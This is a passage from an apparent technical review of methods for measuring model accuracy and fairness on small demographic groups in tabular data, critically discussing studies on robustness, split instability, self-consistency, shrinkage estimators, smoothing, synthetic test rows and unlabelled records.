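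Another result from Ding and colleagues supports the idea that training on fewer but more relevant rows can produce better predictions. On the income task, a single model for the whole country was 81.7% accurate, while separate models for each state, each trained on a small fraction of the rows, were 82.8% accurate overall. The gap between the shares of White and Black people marked positive also fell slightly, from 17.7 to 16.9 percentage points. But each state has thousands of rows, and a group with only 40 would probably do worse with its own model.

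### The choice of model

A developer can also change the learning method without changing the training data. Distributionally robust training, for example, reduces a model's error on the people or groups for which that error is highest, instead of its average error. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared such methods with ordinary ones on eight tabular datasets. It tested 17 types of model in more than 340,000 configurations and measured accuracy for whichever of four groups had the lowest, with the groups usually defined by two categories of race and two of sex.

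Ordinary tree-based models matched or beat the specialised methods on every dataset, although their training takes no account of groups. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost was significantly more accurate than several robust methods, both overall and for the worst group. A specialised method had the highest worst-group accuracy on two datasets, but neither lead was statistically significant. Trees also ran much faster. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 days on a GPU.

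It is unclear why trees did so well. The robust methods need a model that can change smoothly during training, so Gardner and colleagues paired them with neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data. The comparison shows that robust training did not make up for the weaker model, but it does not show that robust training is useless.

The result also provides little evidence about very small groups, which can't be examined separately when race has only two categories. The group with the lowest accuracy may not be a minority. On Adult it is probably White men, who have the highest base rate of the four groups, so a method that raises worst-group accuracy there may do nothing for high-earning Black women. Still, the study gives developers good reason to tune a tree model first and use a special method only if it performs better.

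### Errors in a small group's labels

Predictions for a group with few rows may also depend more on each row being correct. In *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) calculated how many wrong training labels it would take to reverse a prediction. In linear regression, a person's prediction is a weighted sum of all the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. An algorithm can therefore flip the most influential labels first and check whether the prediction crosses the cut-off. A prediction is robust if no set of flips up to a chosen number can reverse it.

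They tested the income task in five states. The numbers of Black people in the table follow from the published shares.

| State | Training rows | Black share | Black people | Robustness gap between White and Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 40,731 | 23.9% | 9,730 | Small |
| Maryland | 26,433 | 23.5% | 6,210 | Small |
| Louisiana | 16,533 | 23.5% | 3,890 | Small |
| Wisconsin | 26,153 | 2.6% | 680 | Large |
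| Oregon | 17,537 | 1.4% | 250 | Large |

Total dataset size does not explain the pattern, since Louisiana has fewer rows than Oregon. In simulated data too, predictions for the minority became less robust as the minority got smaller, while the majority's robustness changed little. In another test, Meyer and colleagues allowed only Black people's labels to be wrong. In Wisconsin, this made predictions far more robust for White people but hardly more robust for Black people, evidently because predictions for Black people depended on the labels of a few hundred other Black people.

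Part of the gap arises because the test sets the number of flips as a percentage of the whole dataset but lets the algorithm concentrate them in one group. One per cent of Wisconsin's rows is about 260 labels, equal to 38% of the number of Black people in the data. In Georgia it is about 410 labels, or 4%. The test measures vulnerability to the worst possible errors, and mistakes scattered at random would do much less damage to a small group.

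COMPAS is an exception to the pattern because predictions were less robust for Black defendants, its largest group, than for White defendants. With 2% of labels wrong, 40.3% of predictions for Black defendants were robust, compared with 56.6% for White defendants. Giving each group half the rows made predictions more robust for White defendants but left average robustness for Black defendants unchanged. Robustness also depends on how close a group's predictions are to the cut-off, because a prediction near it is easy to reverse however many similar people are in the data.

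### Models that learn from examples in the prompt

Most of these experiments trained a new model for every table. A tabular foundation model instead learns in advance from many other datasets. It then takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the remaining rows without further training, which is called in-context learning. Language models can do the same with rows written as text. The labelled rows take the place of a training set, so the model may still do badly on a small group if few of those rows belong to it.

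In an early experiment with language models, *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) found that prioritizing minority-group examples in the prompt made predictions on tabular data fairer. Raising the proportion of underrepresented labels also improved fairness but could make the predictions less accurate. A prompt has limited space, so each added example may displace another, much as in the fixed-size training sets of Rolf and colleagues.

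*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared ways of preprocessing the examples given to three models built for tables, TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT. TabPFN generally offered the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, but some of the measured gaps were very noisy. One gap for TabPFN was 3.3 points, with a spread of 3.9.

Liu (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN on datasets of different sizes and on test rows distributed differently from the labelled rows. TabPFN was more accurate than the comparison models, but its gains in fairness were moderate and inconsistent. They were least reliable when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. Pre-training on a huge number of artificial datasets apparently does not compensate for information missing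 from a particular table.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that many established fairness methods assume the model is trained on the task at hand, but in-context learning skips that training. It therefore builds a fairness goal into pretraining, so that the finished model needs no extra step for each new table. That can change how the model uses a small group's examples, but if the table has only 40 people from the group, the model must still learn what is particular to the group from those 40.

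## Experiments that repeat the data split or the preprocessing

A simpler test of a subgroup result is to rerun the experiment on the same population. If a gap between two groups appears with one random split but not the next, it is weak evidence about the model.

### Ten splits of five datasets

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared four ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, with four designed to make predictions fairer. They used Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data and a file of 118 firefighters who had taken a promotion exam. They trained each method on a random two thirds of the rows, made predictions for the rest, and repeated this ten times.

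One of the study's main measures was disparate impact, which is the share of the disadvantaged group that the model marks positive divided by the same share for the privileged group. A value of 1 means equal shares. Fairness measures varied surprisingly widely between splits, which the researchers believed nobody had reported before. On Adult, one fairness method seemed to offer the best compromise between accuracy and equality for men and women, but its disparate impact changed so much from split to split that it might be a poor choice. This variation was far larger when the groups were combinations of race and sex.

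They also compared a race column that kept all the recorded categories with one that had only "White" and "not White". For a method that adjusts every feature to have the same distribution in each group, the coding usually made no difference to accuracy, but when a support vector machine made the predictions, accuracy was higher with two categories. They suspect that the adjustment loses less information when each group is larger. If so, merging small groups can look like a technical improvement even though it hides how the model treats each of them.

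Later work supports the advice to report several splits. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 1,000 rows from HELOC, a table of credit data, trained a model on them and compared its measured fairness on those rows with that on the full table. Across 10,000 repetitions, the result depended heavily on which rows were sampled. Confidence intervals help but do not remove the problem. For one group in Adult, even the conclusion of the size-adaptive test by Ferrara and colleagues depended on the split.

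A new split changes both the training rows and the test rows, so these experiments cannot show whether a change in subgroup accuracy comes from the model or only from the people it was tested on.

### Whether retrained models agree about a person

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper et al., 2023) separates the effect of changing the training data from the effect of changing the test rows by keeping the test rows fixed within each split. For each split, Cooper and colleagues sampled the original training rows with replacement to make 101 new training sets, trained a model on each, and compared the 101 predictions for every person in the test set. They used ten splits for the smaller datasets and five for the larger ones.

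Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree about a person. If k of B models predict "yes":

self-consistency = 1 − 2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1))

If all 101 models agree, the measure is 1. If they split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, and the person's prediction depends on which model the developer happened to train. A value of at least 0.75 requires 87 or more of the 101 models to agree. The measure does not use the true label, so all 101 models can agree about someone and be wrong.

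With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. The distribution was almost the same for white defendants and all others. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than predictions for women. Women's low base rate may explain this, because a model can confidently predict "no" for most of them.

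#### Leaving out inconsistent predictions

Cooper and colleagues then let the 101 models vote and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. The table gives their results for decision trees, with gaps in percentage points. The first error rates are averages over the individual models, and the second cover only the people who still received a prediction.

| Task and groups | Error, single models | Gap | Left out | Error, remaining people | Gap |
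|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, "women" / men | 33.0% / 31.9% | 1.1 | 65.2% / 65.2% | 9.8% / 9.5% | 0.3 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, women / men | 26.8% / 29.1% | 2.3 | 56.7% / 59.9% | 9.6% / 11.2% | 1.6 |
| California income, women / men | 24.4% / 25.8% | 1.4 | 49.2% / 51.3% | 6.9% / 7.9% | 1.0 |
| California employment, women / men | 24.8% / 20.0% | 4.8 | 22.5% / 22.3% | 17.8% / 12.0% | 5.8 |
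| California public insurance, not White / White | 36.4% / 34.2% | 2.2 | 62.3% / 59.5% | 20.8% / 17.8% | 3.0 |
| New York mortgages, not White / White | 22.7% / 19.6% | 3.1 | 47.1% / 40.9% | 3.9% / 3.2% | 0.7 |

They conclude that, after accounting for arbitrary predictions, most standard benchmarks are close to fair even without a fairness method. They name Adult as one of two exceptions.

The best-supported part of this argument is that a few models are not enough to establish a gap. For logistic regression on German Credit, the error rate averaged 23.3% for "women" and 24.2% for men, but the standard deviation across splits was 6.9 points for the smaller group and 2.9 for the larger. A researcher with one split could have found a gap of several points in either direction. (The file does not reliably record sex, so even the average says nothing about real women.)

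The claim about fairness is weaker. Most of the gaps in the table were already small before anyone was left out, because they are averages over many models. Leaving people out narrowed some gaps and widened others. On the California employment task, women's error rate was 24% higher than men's before people were left out and 48% higher afterwards. The gap varied by only about 0.1 points between splits, so inconsistent models cannot have caused it.

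Leaving people out also removes the hardest cases. On Adult, a random forest was wrong about 17% of people overall but almost 40% of those left out. Somebody still has to decide those cases, and unequal treatment could occur in those decisions instead. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some applications cannot leave so many people without a prediction, but they think referring a case to another process is better than guessing. They also tried making each of the 101 voters a group of models, which left out far fewer people but made more errors on the people it did classify.

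Another problem is the denominator of the paper's false positive and false negative rates. In its tables, the two rates add up to the total error rate, so they are shares of everyone in the group rather than of its negative and positive cases, as is usual. On Adult, missed high earners made up 5.3% of all women and 11.6% of all men, an apparent gap of 6.3 points to men's disadvantage. But men are almost three times as likely to be high earners. Dividing by the base rates in Adult's training part gives a miss rate of about 49% for high-earning women and 38% for high-earning men. That gap of about 11 points is to women's disadvantage, the same direction that Chen and colleagues found.

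Dividing false positives by the whole group, rather than by its members without a new arrest, also makes logistic regression look fairer on COMPAS. Its false positives made up 14.7% of the defendants who were not White and 12.6% of the White defendants. At the base rates in ProPublica's file, the model wrongly flagged about 28% of the non-White defendants without a new arrest and about 21% of the White ones. The gap is then more than seven percentage points instead of about two, and averaging over models would not remove it.

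#### Consistency and the type of model

Inconsistency in the California tasks depends heavily on the type of model, and a lack of data is not the main reason for it. On the public insurance task, the 0.75 rule left out about 61% of people when the models were decision trees, 48% when they were random forests and only 1.5% when they were logistic regression, although all three trained on the same people. Logistic regression also had a lower error rate than single decision trees, by three to four points in each racial group. A developer may therefore be able to make predictions far more consistent by choosing a less flexible model, without collecting more data.

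A stable model can consistently treat a group badly, so this does not prove that the simpler model is fairer. Its gap on that task was 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the trees, and was still 2.7 points after it left out the few inconsistent cases.

### Seven versions of one dataset

Researchers can also get different results because they prepared the data differently. Simson and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Bank Marketing, a dataset of telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank offered clients a long-term deposit, used to predict who accepts. Nine papers had used it in seven ways. The papers drew on two files from the original source and chose age, job, marital status, or both age and job as the protected attributes. They also divided clients into two age groups in three ways, one of which compared people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older.

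The researchers trained 13 models on each version and averaged the results over ten splits. They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. They measured fairness with the equalized-odds difference, commonly defined as the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. If a model finds 80% of the positive cases in one group and 60% in the other, and wrongly flags 10% and 5% of the negative cases, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the equalized-odds difference is 0.20.

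A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across all pairs of versions, the average correlation between the orders of the 13 models was 0.747 for F1 and 0.04 for the equalized-odds difference. Someone choosing the most accurate model would therefore make a similar choice with any version, but the choice of the fairest model would be close to random. The second-best model for fairness in one version was the second-worst in another. Fairness rankings were also unstable for the specialised methods that Friedler and colleagues compared.

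This contrast is partly expected, because some versions measure fairness between age groups and others between clients of different marital status. A model that treats one pair of groups equally may not treat the other pair equally. F1 is computed over all clients, so changing the protected attribute affects it much less.

Sampling noise may also explain part of the disorder in the rankings. Within a version, the best and worst models were 0.20 apart in F1 on average but only 0.10 apart in the equalized-odds difference. Noise can reorder models more easily when their true scores are close, and the fairness measure depends on the positive and negative cases of the smaller group alone. Comparing rankings from two sets of splits of the same version would show how much of the disorder is noise. Whatever the cause, fairness results from two papers that both use Bank Marketing may not be comparable.

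### Missing labels compared with ordinary reruns

Many organisations lack complete demographic records. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether incomplete records change what an audit recommends. The audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for reducing gaps between groups and selected one by a fixed rule. It used four census tasks from folktables, with data from four years and all 50 states, and ignored groups with fewer than 25 test rows.

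Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the methods and compared the audit's recommendation with the one it gave when all labels were available. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when Tomar reran the audit with all labels present and a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). The 37.3% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of serious damage from missing labels.

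The two figures are not directly comparable because a new seed also selected different rows, whereas the audits with missing labels used the same rows as the complete audit. The baseline therefore includes sampling error as well as randomness in training. Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on fixed rows would give a lower baseline, which some of the missing-label results might exceed. The study also used complete labels to measure the gaps and choose a method. An auditor without those labels would be less certain of every subgroup figure, and the experiment does not measure this added uncertainty.

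Two of the methods do nothing without labels, so when no labels were available they produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model. The audit chose among these identical models by alphabetical order, and the rate rose to 60.2%, apparently above the baseline. Counting them as one model reduced the rate to 43.7%.

#### A worst-off group that keeps changing

Tomar looked at cases in which setting a separate cut-off for each group had narrowed a gap by race or sex but made results worse for combinations of the two. In 73.4% of those cases, the race-by-sex group with the lowest accuracy was not the one that had done worst under the ordinary model. Between reruns of the ordinary model, the worst-off group changed 58.4% of the time. The method therefore has some effect, but a rerun would usually have contradicted a claim that a model "works worst for" a particular group.

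The sizes of the groups make this plausible. There were about a dozen groups, with a median size of 161 test rows. For a group of that size, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of groups with similar accuracy.

The same noise affects how large the harm appears. With the separate cut-offs, the hardest-hit group's accuracy typically fell 7.6 points more than the whole population's. Rerunning the ordinary model with no change of method produced a difference of 5.6 points. Tomar therefore wants auditors to publish the results of reruns and how often the worst-off group changes.

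### Clinical models that disagree about a group

An analyst also has to choose a type of model. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) trained a random forest and a logistic regression on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, then tested both on 50,650 admissions from MIMIC-IV and eICU. For each of 158 groups, it measured the gap between the two models' AUCs. Both AUCs come from the same patients, so the gap shows which groups the choice of model affects most.

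In nine groups, the gap was significantly above 0.05, the study's minimum for clinical importance. Eight of the nine were heart patients or a subset of them. The study also gave each group a vulnerability score, which rises with the gap and with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but the group had only 581 patients and the 95% interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397. The broad group of 3,386 heart patients scored 0.193 and was the only one of the nine large enough for adequate statistical power.

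The study had adequate statistical power for 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. After correction for the number of groups, no group met the study's full criteria for high priority. This is weak evidence that the models agree about the smaller groups.

Small groups can also produce false positives. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure reported a difference in 60.6% of runs. Large-sample theory predicted 29.2%, which is already far too high for a useful test. The simulated and predicted rates were closer at about 200 patients.

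The ranking of the groups was no more reliable. The correlation between the groups' vulnerability scores in the test data and their AUC gaps in separate validation data was 0.032. This result gives a hospital no reason to trust the ranking, but it is an imperfect test of stability because the score includes the death rate and the gap does not.

The result depends on which models are compared. Logistic regression had an overall AUC of 0.753 and the random forest 0.802, a difference more than twice the study's limit for treating models as equally good. Some of the disagreement may therefore mean only that logistic regression was the worse model. Among five models, 67 of the 158 groups had at least one pair whose gap exceeded 0.05. But five models make ten pairs, so noise inflates the largest gap.

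### Which instability a larger group would cure

Collecting data on more people from a group would most directly reduce the instability that comes from the test sample. Repeating the split also helps, but the number of group members already in the dataset limits how much. Suppose a dataset has 60 people from a group and a model's true accuracy for that group is 80%. A single test set with 20 of them gives a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. Averaging over many splits eventually tests the model on all 60, which can reduce the standard error to about 5.2 points at best.

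A larger group would also reduce the instability from the training sample, because one unusual person would have less influence on the model. The California results show that this instability can fall slowly for flexible models as the group grows. Averaging many models or choosing a simpler one may reduce it more without adding rows. Neither method removes a gap that is the same in every training sample, such as the one on the employment task.

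The effect of the random seed is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the seed alone. Such an experiment would keep the training and test rows fixed and repeat only the random steps of training, such as a random forest's choice of features. In a larger group, changes in individual predictions would partly cancel out, so the group's accuracy would vary less between seeds, but the prediction for any one person could still depend on the seed. A developer can reduce that dependence, however small the group is, by averaging the predictions of models trained with different seeds.

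More rows would not settle the analyst's choices. A bank with ten times as many clients could measure the gap between younger and older people more precisely, but it would still have to choose whether to divide them at 25, at 60 or at both. If those choices really produce different gaps, a larger dataset will show the difference more clearly, not remove it.

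## Estimating a small group's accuracy with outside information

A researcher who has only 20 test rows from a group and cannot get more may be able to improve the accuracy estimate by using the model's results on other groups, artificial rows, or real but unlabeled records. These methods all reduce noise but add some bias. Whether the estimate improves overall depends on how much the small group differs from the data used in its place, which is usually unknown.

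### Testing a method on hidden data

Researchers compare estimation methods on a group large enough for the model's accuracy on it to be well established. They hide most of the group's rows, give each method the few that remain, and repeat this many times. The best method is the one whose estimates come closest to the known accuracy over these repetitions, usually measured by mean squared error. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

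*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), the main comparison of shrinkage methods, repeats the sampling 1,000 times and treats the accuracy on the full dataset as the truth. Its tabular experiments keep every group with at least 20 rows, so the "truth" for the smallest groups is itself noisy. This probably makes shrinkage look slightly worse than it is, because noise spreads the groups' scores apart and shrinkage pulls them together.

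A bigger limitation is that no such test can include the 18 Native Americans in COMPAS, since nobody knows a model's true accuracy for them. The test measures how well a method works on a small sample of a large group. If groups that are actually small differ more from the majority than these large groups do, the results will be too optimistic.

### Shrinkage in numbers

Suppose a model is right on 14 of a group's 20 test rows, an observed accuracy of 70%, but a researcher would have predicted 85% from its results on other groups. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two figures, with more weight on whichever is likely to be closer to the truth.

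The uncertainty of the observed figure is its squared standard error, 0.70 × 0.30 / 20 = 0.0105, which is a standard error of 10.2 points. The uncertainty of the prediction is the typical squared distance between predicted and true accuracy, written A. If such predictions are typically off by five points, A is 0.05² = 0.0025. The weight on the group's own result is then

A / (A + squared standard error) = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0105) = 0.19

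The group's own result of 70% has a weight of 0.19 and the prediction of 85% has a weight of 0.81, so the combined estimate is 0.19 × 70% + 0.81 × 85%, or about 82%. If the two errors are independent, these weights minimize the expected squared error. The typical error of the combined estimate is 4.5 points, compared with 10.2 for the group's own result and 5 for the prediction.

The table shows the estimate for larger groups with the same observed accuracy, and for predictions that are typically off by ten points instead of five.

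| People in the group | Estimate if predictions are off by 5 points | Estimate if predictions are off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 76.8% | 72.6% |
| 500 | 72.2% | 70.6% |

Everything therefore depends on A, which researchers have to estimate from all the groups together:

A = average over groups of [(observed − predicted)² − squared standard error]

A negative result counts as zero. The subtraction is the same kind used for the corrected variance between groups, but with distances from the predictions instead of the mean. This step gives "empirical Bayes" its name, because it estimates A from the data, whereas a Bayesian would choose A in advance.

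The estimate of A is reliable only with many groups. Suppose A is 0.0025, every group has a squared standard error of 0.0105, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The formula will then return zero about 2% of the time with 200 groups and about 40% of the time with eight. When it returns zero, every group's estimate is its predicted accuracy, regardless of the results on its own rows.

The usual standard error is also zero for a perfect score. If a model is right for all five members of a group, the group's own result therefore gets a weight of one and the estimate stays at 100%, even though estimates for such small groups need the most shrinking. Calculating the standard error from the predicted accuracy instead would avoid this.

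### Empirical Bayes and its relatives

The version that Fogliato and colleagues tested predicts accuracy with XGBoost. It estimates the squared standard error for every group and splits the groups into two halves. It fits a regression to the first half, predicts the accuracy of each group in the second, and uses the prediction errors to calculate A and the weights. The two halves then swap roles. Without the split, a flexible regression could fit the noise in the groups it was trained on, and its predictions for those groups would look more accurate than they are. A would then be too small, and the method would shrink the estimates too far toward the predictions.

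The tabular tests covered eight tasks: the five census tasks from folktables with 2018 data for New York, COMPAS, and two tables of school grades. The groups were combinations of attributes such as race, age and sex. On six of the eight tasks, empirical Bayes was at least as precise as both the group's own result and the regression's prediction. Its advantage over the prediction was clearest on the employment and income tasks, where the prediction alone hardly improved on the group's own result. On the moving house and commuting time tasks, empirical Bayes and the prediction were almost identical, which by the formula means that A was close to zero and the groups' own rows had almost no influence.

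The exceptions were COMPAS and the maths grades, where the regression's prediction did better than the combination, though both methods still did better than the group's own result. Both tables had fewer than ten groups, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest was too few to fit the regression and estimate A well. A researcher applying empirical Bayes to the few race categories in COMPAS therefore has little reason to trust the weights.

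The size of the gain is easier to judge from their larger experiments on language models, in which the groups were topics or tasks. With ten questions per group, empirical Bayes had a squared error 19% lower than the group's own result in the median dataset, about the same improvement as adding two questions to each group. With 50 questions per group, its squared error was 14% lower, while that of the prediction alone was 52% higher. The gain is useful and requires no extra test data, but it is much smaller than the reduction of about 80% in the worked example, which shrinkage achieves only when the predictions are good.

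Structured regression puts the shrinkage inside the regression. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues proposed it in *A Structured Regression Approach for Evaluating Model Performance Across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024), and Fogliato and colleagues give the quantity that it minimises:

sum over groups of (predicted − observed)² / squared standard error + λ × sum of the absolute values of the coefficients

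Because of the division, a noisy group has little influence on the fit. The second term, known as the lasso, penalizes every coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero. Suppose the coefficients include one for women, one for Black people and one for Black women. If the data for Black women match what the first two coefficients imply, the third stays at zero. It becomes non-zero only if their results depart from that pattern by enough to justify the penalty. As λ approaches zero, a regression with a coefficient for every group reproduces the observed accuracies. The value of λ comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to part of the data and checks it on the rest.

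In the language-model tests, empirical Bayes beat structured regression on almost all datasets, but usually only slightly. Both reduced the squared error by roughly 30% on average. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that practitioners should use whichever is easier to implement.

SureMap, by Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), starts from a normal distribution over the accuracies of all groups at once. Groups that share attributes are correlated in this distribution, so results for Black women inform the estimate for Black women over 60. SureMap then finds the most probable accuracies given the data. It tunes the starting distribution with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates a method's squared error from the same data that the method uses. This suits small groups because, unlike cross-validation, it doesn't require setting rows aside. SureMap can also use other organisations'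 evaluations of the same model. A hospital with 20 patients from a group could use other hospitals' results for that group, which are likely to be a better guide than its own results for everyone else.

### Cross-Prior Smoothing

Both shrinkage and structured regression need a number of groups to learn from. The smoothing method that Briscoe and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of jumps in small groups' scores needs only two sets of people, the group and everyone else. It works on the four cells of the confusion matrix. For each cell,

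smoothed share = (group's count + λ × everyone else's share) / (group's size + λ)

This is like adding λ imaginary people to the group and assuming the model is as accurate for them as for everyone else. If the model is right for 85% of everyone else and λ = 10, the group with 14 correct answers out of 20 has an estimated accuracy of (14 + 8.5) / 30 = 75%.

The weight depends on the group's size but not on how much groups differ, so any choice of λ implicitly assumes a typical difference. Comparing the formula with the one for shrinkage shows that, at an accuracy of about 85%, a λ of 10 is best if the group's true accuracy is typically 11 points from everyone else's. If the typical difference were five points, λ should be about 50.

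Briscoe and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and on a random forest's predictions for eight racial groups in the folktables income data. For each of ten groups, they drew a million samples of every size from 5 to 150 and compared the results with the full group's score. Smoothing lowered the mean squared error for all 15 measures in every experiment. Values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, but values of 40 or more tended to do worse than a value of 10. Adding one to each cell, a common alternative that uses no outside data, sometimes did worse than no smoothing.

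Smoothing's success in every comparison is less surprising than it looks. By the paper's formulas for bias and variance, smoothing with λ = 10 reduces the squared error for a group of 20 people on whom the model's true accuracy is 65%, unless the model is right for more than about 89% of everyone else. Few groups in these datasets differ that much from everyone else. The million repetitions make each result precise, but they don't increase the number of groups tested.

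To show that the method works even for a group that is known to differ, Briscoe and colleagues compared the cells for Black defendants in COMPAS with those for all other defendants. The others' cells were a closer match than a uniform guess of 25% per cell. That is a low bar, since a uniform guess supposes that the model is wrong half the time. The cells imply an accuracy of 62% for Black defendants and 70% for the others, so anyone who relied on the others alone would overstate accuracy by eight points. (The cells also imply a true positive rate of 21% for Black defendants, whereas ProPublica's published counts give 72%, so the paper must have used a different cut-off, outcome or version of the file.)

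Smoothing also replaces undefined scores with numbers, which can mislead readers. If a group has no positive cases, its smoothed true positive rate is everyone else's rate. The table then shows a normal-looking figure that uses no data from the group, so leaving the cell blank would be more honest.

### Synthetic test rows

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) uses synthetic data to estimate a small group's accuracy, rather than adjusting a score. The paper's method, 3S, trains a generative model on the real test set, uses it to generate many new rows for the small group, and measures the predictive model's accuracy on those rows. The generator is CTGAN, a neural network that learns to produce realistic table rows.

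The generator is trained only on data the researcher already has, so it cannot add facts about the group. Researchers hope it will learn relationships from the whole table, such as how income rises with education, and apply them to a group with too few rows to show them clearly. This again borrows information from other groups, but less visibly, since no single number measures how much of the answer came from them.

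For Adult, van Breugel and colleagues used a test set of 2,100 rows and treated accuracy on another 19,600 rows as the true accuracy. They repeated this with ten different test sets and report that the synthetic rows gave more accurate estimates for small groups than the real rows did. Their appendix compares three generators and lists the errors for five groups whose shares match those of the races in Adult. The table shows the errors with CTGAN beside the average error that sampling theory predicts for the real rows if the model is right for 87% of each group.

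| Group's share of rows | Real test rows, about | Expected error with real rows, in points | Error with synthetic rows, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (White) | 1,800 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 9% (Black) | 200 | 1.9 | 17.6 |
| 3% (Asian-Pac-Islander) | 60 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 20 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The synthetic rows greatly improved the estimates for the two smallest groups, but for Black people their error was about nine times what the 200 real rows should give. That error varied by only about 0.3 points, so an unlucky test set cannot explain it. The generator must have misrepresented this group in some systematic way.

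None of the method's safeguards would have caught this reliably. van Breugel and colleagues choose a generator by how closely its rows resemble the real table as a whole, a check that can easily miss a fault affecting 9% of the table. CTGAN was the best of the three by that standard. The other two had errors of 16 to 38 points for every race. To estimate uncertainty, they train several generators and use the spread of the results as the interval. Across five datasets, these intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true value more often. But the spread measures only how much the generators' results differ, so if the generators share a fault, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

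They also tried pooling the real and synthetic rows, and report almost consistent benefits. Pooling weights the synthetic rows by their number, regardless of their quality. The method generates as many rows for each group as the largest group has, so 200 real rows for Black people would be pooled with about 1,800 synthetic ones, and most of the 17.6-point error would remain. A researcher with a few hundred real rows should trust those rows over the pooled data.

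For combinations of two attributes, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic rows and 20.3 with real ones. The second figure is hard to explain by sampling error alone. The comparison left out combinations with fewer than 100 rows. If that limit applies to the large reference set, even the smallest combination would have about 11 test rows, and sampling error would average about ten points at worst. Synthetic rows may still help with these combinations, but the size of the advantage is doubtful.

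### Records without labels

Most benchmark tables have a label in every row, but a hospital checking a model on its own patients may have thousands of records and verified outcomes for only a few. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the unlabelled records too, provided that several models have scored them.

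Their method assumes that truly positive records have one characteristic pattern of scores across the models and truly negative records have another. It estimates each unlabelled record's label from the models' average score, estimates the two patterns, uses them to improve the label estimates, and repeats. This gives each record a probability of being positive. The method then draws a full set of labels from these probabilities 500 times, calculates the accuracy or any other measure each time, and averages the results. For a subgroup, it draws the labels and calculates the measure using only that group's records.

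Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method on the Boston emergency-department records that Movva and colleagues had also used, with nine models that predicted death or rapid transfer to intensive care. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled records, it reduced the estimation error by a factor of 2.6 for racial groups, 5.3 for the sexes and 2.4 for age groups, compared with using the labelled records alone. These factors are averages over four measures, including accuracy and the AUC.

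The comparison makes the method look better than it should, because 20 labelled records are almost useless for studying race. At the proportions in these records, a sample of that size would include about three Black patients and one Asian patient, and about 30% of samples would include no Asian patients. Where a group had no labelled records, the baseline used the score for everyone. An older method that recalibrates one model at a time did nearly as well on race. Its error was 41% of the baseline's, compared with 39% for the newer method.

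The advantage also shrinks as labels accumulate. Averaged over five tasks, the method's error in estimating accuracy on the whole population was 5.6 times smaller than the error from labels alone with 20 labels, 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100. On one task, predicting a property of molecules, 100 labels alone estimated accuracy better than the method did. More models help if each adds information. On a task about toxic comments, the average error fell from 4.7 points with two models to 2.2 with seven.

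The method learns one relationship between scores and outcomes from everybody and applies it to each group, which is its main weakness for audits. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of scores have a 20% risk overall but a 35% risk in one small group. The method will assign a 20% risk to members of that group with that pattern. If the models underestimate that group's risk, the estimated labels will underestimate it too, and the models will look better than they are.

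Prediction-powered methods try to correct such errors using the available labels. Suppose a separate program estimates that a model is right for 90% of a group's 1,000 unlabelled patients. For the group's 20 labelled patients, the program estimated 88%, but the model was right for only 75%. The program's estimate was 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the group is 90 − 13 = 77%. This correction removes the program's systematic error on average, even if that error is peculiar to the group. But it rests on 20 people, so it reduces the noise only if the program can identify fairly well which individual predictions are wrong. Prediction-powered smoothing, which Kawano and colleagues published in September 2026, combines this correction with smoothing across groups, so that a small group's noisy correction can draw on data from other groups. That restores some precision, but also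 the risk that people in the other groups are different.

#### Clinical models that change the outcome

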